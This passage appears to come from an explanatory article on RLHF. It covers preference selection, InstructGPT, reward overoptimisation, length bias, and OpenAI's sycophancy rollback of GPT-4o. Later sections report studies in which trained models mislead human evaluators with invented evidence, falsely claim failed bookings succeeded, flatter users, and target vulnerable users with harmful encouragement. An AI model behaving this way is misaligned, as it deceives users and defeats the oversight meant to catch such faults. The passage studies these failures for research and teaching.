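| Pair with the most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are probably strong (DTS) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Best and worst of all 30, after judging every one (MaxMin) | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Answers from a large and a small Qwen model, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | +0.137 | +0.100 |
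| Probably strong and probably weak answer (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Pair with the largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax is the rule most similar to the 2017 one. It did worse than random choice for fine-tuning, and its small advantage for the reward model is within the noise. The two rules that Melikidze and colleagues propose, DRTS and DeltaUCB, are designed to choose pairs with a large difference in quality instead. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on a full dataset built without active selection.

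This is probably because DPO learns from the contrast between the two answers. When both are strong, the judge's preference may rest on a trivial difference, but training still pushes the model away from the losing answer. *Random Is Hard to Beat* found no benefit from selecting comparisons for DPO, which is compatible with these results if the rules it tested didn't select for large gaps between answers.

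More than half of DRTS's advantage over random choice came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, on which another language model judges the answers. We don't know whether people would prefer the resulting chatbot to the same extent. DRTS also reduces only the number of judgements needed, because all 30 models still have to write an answer to every prompt.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) avoids the extra computation of an ensemble by estimating uncertainty only for the roughly 512 weights in the last layer of a single reward model. Its selection rule favours both strong answers and uncertain comparisons. On a small mathematical test problem, weighting the two equally required the fewest comparisons. The language-model test used an existing preference dataset.

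### When near-ties are worth asking about

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend almost the opposite of looking for large gaps, because they have a different goal. They want the reward model to name the right winner for every pair in a fixed collection. For each pair, the answers so far give an estimated score gap and a margin of error. Many earlier methods consider only the margin of error. Zhao and Jun's simpler method, a greedy rule, asks about the pair with the largest

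remaining uncertainty = margin of error − |estimated gap|

Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2 with a margin of 1.5. Its true gap is at least 0.5, so the winner is already clear, and the remaining uncertainty (the margin minus the estimated gap) is −0.5. Another pair has an estimated gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.6, so either answer could be better, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.4. A rule based on the margin alone would ask about the first pair because its margin is larger, even though its winner is already known.

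The greedy rule can need far fewer answers. Suppose there are 100 unrelated kinds of pair, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule based on the margin alone needs about 100 / 0.1² = 10,000 answers to get every winner right. The greedy rule needs about 100 + 1 / 0.1² = 200, because its extra questions are about the one close pair.

Zhao and Jun also give a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee on its label complexity, the number of answers it needs to name every winner correctly with a chosen probability. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case, while this one depends on how close the actual pairs are. Its main term is the square of the ratio

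margin of error / true gap

for the pair where this ratio is largest, when the questions are divided among the pairs in the best possible way. They prove that no algorithm with the same guarantee can improve on this term by more than a constant and some logarithmic factors, provided that the score gaps are bounded. The guarantee has a price. The proof requires that the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used for the final fit, so the algorithm has to ask all its chosen questions a second time.

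The theory also assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, that no pair is exactly tied, and that asking about the same pair again yields an independent judgement. With a gap of 0.1, raters pick the better answer only 52.5% of the time, so it would take about 1,600 judgements of that one pair to put the result two standard errors from an even split. The greedy rule can need fewer judgements when other pairs provide information about the close one. But if a chatbot picks the wrong answer in such a near-tie, that answer is hardly any worse for the user. Zhao and Jun leave open how a reward model's accuracy affects the chatbot trained on it. They tested their methods on existing preference datasets and on synthetic data, where the methods needed fewer judgements than earlier ones.

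### Choosing who answers

A system can also choose the rater. Zhao and Jun cite a 2024 method by Liu, Shi and Sun called dual active learning, which selects comparisons and also takes account of how expert each labeller is. The Bradley-Terry model shows why the two choices belong together. Let a rater's reliability be k, so that the chance of picking the better answer is σ(k × gap). The statistical information that one reply gives about the gap is

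k² × P × (1 − P)

where P is that chance. On a near-tie, a rater with k = 2 supplies four times as much information as a rater with k = 1. On a pair with a gap of 3, the less reliable rater supplies more (0.045 against 0.010), because the expert's answer is almost certain in advance. Expert time is therefore best spent on close pairs.

This reasoning depends on all raters sharing the same scores and differing only in how reliably they report them. If they want different things, sending questions to the most "reliable" raters also determines whose preferences count. When Zhou and Biyik trained reward models on answers from crowd workers, none of their five methods predicted the answers well. They attribute this to differences in the workers' preferences, which their method isn't designed to represent.

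Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, send each comparison to one of two machine judges. A fast reward model, trained on 6,766 preference pairs, handles most comparisons, and DeepSeek-R1, a slower language model that reasons before it answers, takes the uncertain ones. The reward model measures separately how evenly matched a pair is and how far it lies from the training data, and only pairs far from the training data go to DeepSeek-R1. Familiar near-ties stay with the reward model because a stronger judge can't do much about a pair on which people are evenly split.

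On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges are misled by an answer's style, the reward model was right 68.0% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. Sending the most uncertain 44% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 gave an accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 77.1% for the same number of pairs chosen at random. The benefit for a chatbot trained on these judgements was small. It won 28.1% of its contests on the Arena-Hard benchmark without DeepSeek-R1, 28.5% when about 18% of comparisons were sent to DeepSeek-R1 at random, and 29.8% when the same share was chosen by uncertainty.

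Xu and colleagues suggest that people could judge the uncertain pairs instead, and that their answers could be added to the reward model's training data. Either way, the reward model's confident mistakes would go uncorrected. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, the reward model alone was right 44.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Sending the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached 78.9% when it judged every pair.

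## InstructGPT: training a language model on labellers' rankings

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had learned to predict the next word of internet text, and it often didn't do what users asked. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method used to train the backflip to this problem and called the result InstructGPT. Liu and colleagues describe its training pipeline as the standard one for language models.

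### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a labelling company. It tested applicants on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how well they wrote answers to delicate prompts. Applicants also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and an average mark of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. Selecting people who agree with the researchers makes the labels more consistent, but also brings the labellers' taste closer to the researchers'.

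Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35.

OpenAI asked the labellers to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. It told them to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say the second order reflected what they really cared about. Training on it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, which they left to later work. The reward model was therefore trained on priorities that its developers didn't fully share.

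The researchers also told labellers to reward answers that admit uncertainty. They suspect this is why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

### From rankings to a reward model

Training had three stages:

1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, most of which the labellers had written themselves.
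2. Labellers ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
3. PPO trained the model to score higher on about 31,000 further prompts, with no new human judgements.

Customers trying out earlier versions of the model supplied most of the prompts for ranking and all of those for PPO. More than 96% of the data was in English.

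Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so if a labeller puts four answers in the order A, B, C, D, the reward model learns from six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. Nine answers give 36 comparisons. The 33,000 prompts therefore yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

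Ranking nine answers saves the labeller a great deal of reading, since comparing the 36 pairs separately would mean reading 72 answers instead of nine. But the pairs aren't independent, so a labeller who wrongly puts the best answer last gets eight pairs wrong at once. A ranking also can't record a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate comparisons might reveal.

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, because each answer took part in up to K − 1 separate updates. They solved this by handling all the pairs from one prompt in a single update and averaging the loss:

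loss for one prompt = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(higher-ranked answer) − r(lower-ranked answer))

The sum over all the pairs is divided by the number of pairs, so a prompt with nine answers counts no more than a prompt with four. The network also has to process each answer only once.

For the PPO stage, the researchers set a penalty of 0.02 per unit of KL divergence, which corresponds to an optimisation pressure of β = 50. The exact solution to the objective would multiply the odds of one answer over another by e⁵⁰ for every point by which the first outscored the second. Training sampled 256,000 answers and almost certainly stopped far short of that solution.

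PPO alone made the model worse at some older tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". A heavier KL penalty didn't fully reverse it. Mixing in updates on GPT-3's original training text worked better, and they named the version trained this way InstructGPT.

### What the labellers preferred, and who they were

The researchers tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data had not been used to train it. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. The extra training used less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

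Labellers who had supplied no training data liked InstructGPT about as much as those who had, so it hadn't merely learned the quirks of its own labellers. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, it made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% of the time, against 41%). InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but did no better without that instruction, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be offensive. This could be expected of a model whose labellers put helpfulness first.

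Pairs of training labellers agreed on 73% of comparisons. Assuming they would agree on half by chance, their kappa was about 0.45, compared with about 0.8 for Google's policy experts. The reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. They were right 72% of the time for labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and 70% of the time for labellers left out of their training.

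Ouyang and colleagues are careful to say whose preferences these were. Paid labellers made the choices. The researchers wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers determined which tasks the model practised, and for most of the project OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. A labeller usually couldn't see what a customer wanted an answer for. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so the data rarely show where labellers would have disagreed. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that these were the right people to ask. They suggest that when a text particularly affects a minority, the judgements of labellers from that group might count for more.

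### When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Measuring overoptimisation directly would be expensive, because it would take a great many human judgements at every level of optimisation pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, treating its score as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and then optimised a language model against each proxy. As optimisation continued, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

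Two formulas fit the gold score well. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and on the proxy. The gold score rises faster at first when a is larger and peaks sooner when b is larger. The peak is at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N selection and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

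In best-of-N selection, the divergence depends only on N and equals log N − (N − 1)/N. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, 16 drafts give a divergence of 1.84 and a d of 1.35, so the gold score is 1.35 × (1 − 0.25 × 1.35), or about 0.90. The score peaks at 1.00 with about 147 drafts. With 60,000 drafts it falls to 0.66, slightly above the 0.64 from four drafts.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

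Random error in the proxy can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with higher proxy scores then raises the gold score, on average, by half as much as the proxy score, however high the scores go. A fall requires another kind of error, such as one that gets worse among the unusual answers that heavy optimisation finds.

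Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. The KL penalty worked much like stopping early, because the gold score at a given distance from the starting model was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their settings.

The problem also affects DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) names the 2022 experiment as its closest empirical precedent and adds a theory in which the amount of preference data and the distance a model may move are separate budgets.

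In the gold-model experiment, the judge is right by definition, but human judges make mistakes. A reward model that predicts their judgements perfectly will reproduce those mistakes.

### Longer answers

Raters often prefer longer answers, and training can exploit this. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three preference datasets: WebGPT, which contains human judgements of long answers to questions; Stack, which contains upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange; and RLCD, which contains dialogues with preferences generated by a language model. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length.

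| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Wins against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, but a panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI's models decided the wins, and these judges may favour length themselves. Length alone was also not enough to win. The longest of eight drafts from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these drafts were longer than the answers from the length-only training. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetition, so a model that has to write more learns to add detail. Some of the extra length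 may therefore be useful to the reader.

The length bias was hard to remove. On WebGPT, balancing the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones eliminated the link between length and reward, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the same balancing barely weakened the link. Another change to the training data halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length during training doesn't stop overoptimisation and may even make it worse.

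These models are old, but developers still face the problem. Meta had to screen the training pairs for its chat characters for length, and an attractive style often caused errors in the 2025 reward model that Xu and colleagues tested.

### More confident answers

A confident tone can hide factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively. Crowd workers then marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. Leaving out refusals, they found these rates of factual error:

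| Instruction on tone | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers may really have been more accurate because they were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements aren't strictly unbiased either.

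Answers that sounded more assertive also received higher marks for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This suggests that preference training will make models more assertive, but the direct evidence is weaker. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality, but the two companies' models differ in many other ways. Instructions to labellers can also make a model less assertive. InstructGPT's labellers followed instructions to reward humility, and the resulting model hedged too much.

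The bias is in the readers, so a newer model wouldn't remove it, though it might make fewer errors for them to miss. Raters also tend to like answers that agree with them, which is one source of sycophancy.

### Convincing people without being right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether optimisation makes answers harder for people to judge. In one task, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

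The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, each with a different reward model. One reward model had learned from general votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots. The other had learned from people's judgements of similar answers and arguments, made without a time limit. For programming, there was too little human data to train a reward model, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest available tests and 0 otherwise. This was meant to imitate the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

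| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more often correct after training. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of answers that evaluators approved rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with the general reward and from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific reward. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' error rate rose by more than twice as much as their overall approval rate. Since correctness barely changed, they must also have been rejecting more correct answers, and their judgements ended up less accurate than random guessing.

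The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with subtly faulty reasoning. Their programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The rewards were not designed to encourage deception. Wen and colleagues also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at spotting a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the models in this study.

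Three minutes is far too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully, so the question-answering results apply to hurried reviewers who rely heavily on the model's argument. Both models were also small. Stronger models would presumably get more of these questions right, but reviewers would have the same difficulty with work they can't check in the time available.

### Adding tests, rubrics and machine judges

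Developers now also use rewards that don't come directly from human preferences. Liu and colleagues list verifiable rewards and feedback from AI judges among the recent extensions of RLHF.

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. A persuasive tone doesn't affect the outcome, but the check has to cover everything that matters. The programming reward used by Wen and colleagues was a check of this kind, and it went wrong because it used two easy tests, while the full set averaged 34 per problem, so a program could earn the reward and still fail the rest. Many tasks have no obvious check, such as brainstorming and open-ended writing, which made up about 57% of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's ranking data.

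A written rubric, like the one the judge used in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, replaces one overall verdict with several specific questions. This helps with a weakness of single scores, which Hosking and colleagues found fell sharply when a model refused a reasonable request but much less when it got facts wrong. But raters still need the knowledge to answer the rubric's questions. The crowd workers missed errors in authoritative answers even though they were asked specifically about factual accuracy and told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

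AI judges can mark far more answers than people, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, are harder to mislead with style than an ordinary reward model. A judge trained on human preferences may still share people's biases, as Singhal and colleagues suspected of their simulated panel.

Developers can also combine several sources of reward, as Meta did with annotators' rankings and users' reactions. If one source is a test, adding the rewards together can let a high score from another source outweigh a failed test. Suppose a program earns 1 point if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a reward model adds up to 2 points for presentation. A broken program with 1.8 points for presentation then beats a working one with 0.5, by 1.8 to 1.5. Developers can prevent this by awarding presentation points only to programs that pass the tests.

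## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' reactions

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests with users, but it flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI believes that an additional reward, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, contributed to the failure.

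### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a milder case in which a user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

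Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

The previous version, from late March, had the same problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates, including the March one, as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

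### How the update may have tipped the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and newer data. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the combination weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but has no evidence of a broad effect.

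Changes that each seem harmless can cause a failure when combined, as an invented example shows. Suppose a candid answer's total reward is 1 point higher than a flattering one's, the base model gives both equally often, and β is 3. By the formula for the trained system, the flattering answer then appears 5% of the time. A single change that cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.6 raises this to 23%, and one that cuts it by 0.3 raises it to 11%. If developers make one change of 0.6 and two of 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 and appears 65% of the time. The primary reward can therefore stop determining which answer is more common, even if its weight never changes.

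Neither of OpenAI's posts about the incident gives the actual weights or reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a more definite explanation, reporting that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

It is also unclear how new this use of the buttons was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have trained on the thumbs data this way before, despite collecting it for years. But OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs feedback as a regular part of how it teaches its models. If the reward was new in April, it can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic.

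### Why the tests missed it

Before a launch, OpenAI runs offline evaluations, in which a model answers fixed sets of prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The update generally did well on these. OpenAI also runs A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their behaviour with everyone else's, and the users who tried the update liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it stood out among several candidates because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily.

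The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. Flattery that won users' approval would improve a model's results on these measures, so the tests weren't an independent check on the new reward. A separate test for sycophancy could have exposed the problem, but OpenAI's deployment process didn't include one. The company's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

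OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk with each new model before launch. Some of them felt that this one was slightly off. OpenAI says that these testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. OpenAI had to choose between its testers' doubts and its users' approval. It launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

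### What hearts taught Meta's chatbot

Meta has published a controlled experiment with a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how it trained a chatbot on the hearts that users of Meta AI can give a reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. The researchers assembled a million examples, in which they raised the share of hearts to 10%, and trained a model to predict the probability p that a reply would get a heart:

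loss = −log p if the reply received a heart, −log(1 − p) if it did not

This method doesn't need pairs of answers, so it doesn't use the Bradley-Terry model. Raising the share of hearts in the data inflates p, but the scores can still rank answers by how likely they are to get a heart.

The predictions worked well on ten earlier chatbots. Each chatbot's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. However, Meta hadn't directly trained any of them to earn hearts, so this doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a system is trained to raise it.

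The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. In all three, they gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned live users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
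|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 9.7% gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although one user may send many. The percentages for helpfulness are hard to interpret, because only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful. Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both trained versions.

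The rise in "bye" is an example of overoptimisation. Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even in response to gibberish. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

But goodbyes can explain only a little of the gain. Per million replies, the version with the highest weight received about 280 extra hearts and produced about 21,000 extra replies containing "bye". If a goodbye doubled a reply's chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2%, the extra goodbyes would account for about 21 of the 280. Among the other changes, the researchers mainly noticed a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Unlike constant goodbyes, which are obviously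 a fault, a more cheerful tone may be better or worse depending on what the user needs.

The heart model also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely reward a chatbot for refusing. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward. They suggest addressing the goodbyes by counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is high.

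### Who reacts, and when

When users give only one heart per thousand replies, the signal depends heavily on who reacts. Suppose a thousand people receive a flattering answer and another thousand a candid one. The flattering answer delights 100 people, of whom 5% give a heart. The candid answer helps 600, but they feel less strongly, and only 0.5% of them give a heart. The flattering answer gets five hearts and the candid one three, although the candid answer served six times as many people. Collecting more data doesn't correct this, because the same kinds of people react each time. With so few people reacting, a small number of users can also distort the signal, deliberately or not.

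Users also react before they have tested the advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a job and start a business can immediately judge how encouraging the answer is, but may need a year to find out whether it was right. A thumbs-up given at the time stays in the training data even if the business fails. In its first explanation of the April update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

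These effects don't require people to prefer flattery on reflection. Where they do prefer it, as some experiments suggest, training can amplify the preference.

### Learning which users to mislead

The April update was sycophantic enough for many users to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a fault that would be harder to find. They trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful answers.

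The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models simulated the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more conversations like those with especially high ratings and fewer like those with especially low ones. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, a method related to DPO that learns from single rated answers instead of pairs. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated chatbot.

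The simulated users came to the chatbot with four kinds of request, and it learned a different way to please them in each:

- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, such as taking drugs, it encouraged them.
- When it tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed, it claimed to have succeeded, because users couldn't see the error.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it left out the risks.
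- When users asked about politics, it agreed strongly with their views, however extreme.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds when all the users rewarded them. That result was partly to be expected, because the researchers had designed the users to approve. In a more informative test of the first situation, only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit, and their background information suggested that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice, even when the background information didn't mention gullibility.

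Two per cent is enough because the model doesn't have to treat everyone alike. Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve only of sensible advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sensible advice earns 98 approvals, but a model that can tell the groups apart can earn all 100 by giving each group what it approves of. The majority's ratings don't prevent this, because those users rate only their own conversations.

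Average results can hide such behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A random sample of 100 conversations would include only about two with susceptible users, and an A/B test that reports averages would show happier users.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing in existing safety data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the standard tests, so it could make a model look safer than it was. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of their trips instead.

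The study involved no real users, partly for ethical reasons, and real users may not reveal their susceptibility so clearly. The models were also small, though Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. There is no evidence that the April update singled out vulnerable people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died, but case reports can't show whether training on approval caused the crises.

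### Would longer-term satisfaction be a better reward?

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help when users come to regret advice they liked at first. But someone still using ChatGPT after a month has read many answers, and it is hard to tell which of them persuaded that person to stay. The Meta researchers warn that long-term signals such as retention (whether users keep coming back) can be much harder to predict from a model's answers than hearts are.

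Quick reactions help predict retention. Among new users of Meta AI, those whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts makes people stay, since people who enjoy the chatbot may both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten points is also a very large difference, 100 times the average share of 0.1%.

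More seriously, people may return to a chatbot that isn't good for them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, people in the A/B tests were more likely to return daily with the April update, so a reward for returning would have favoured it. They also describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already struggling may have used it more.

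A system rewarded for long-term satisfaction can also earn reward by changing what satisfies the user. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, but it was unstable, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two turns. Asking users some weeks later whether the advice had worked would measure its quality better, although only some would answer.

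In August 2025, OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but it did not explain either change. It still tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it regards as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT pointed staff to goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

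### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

In its two posts, OpenAI made these main commitments:

- to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- to give more weight to hands-on testing by experts, and to let some volunteers try new versions early
- to test for sycophancy before deployment, and to improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
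- to train models away from sycophancy, and let users choose between personalities
- to announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

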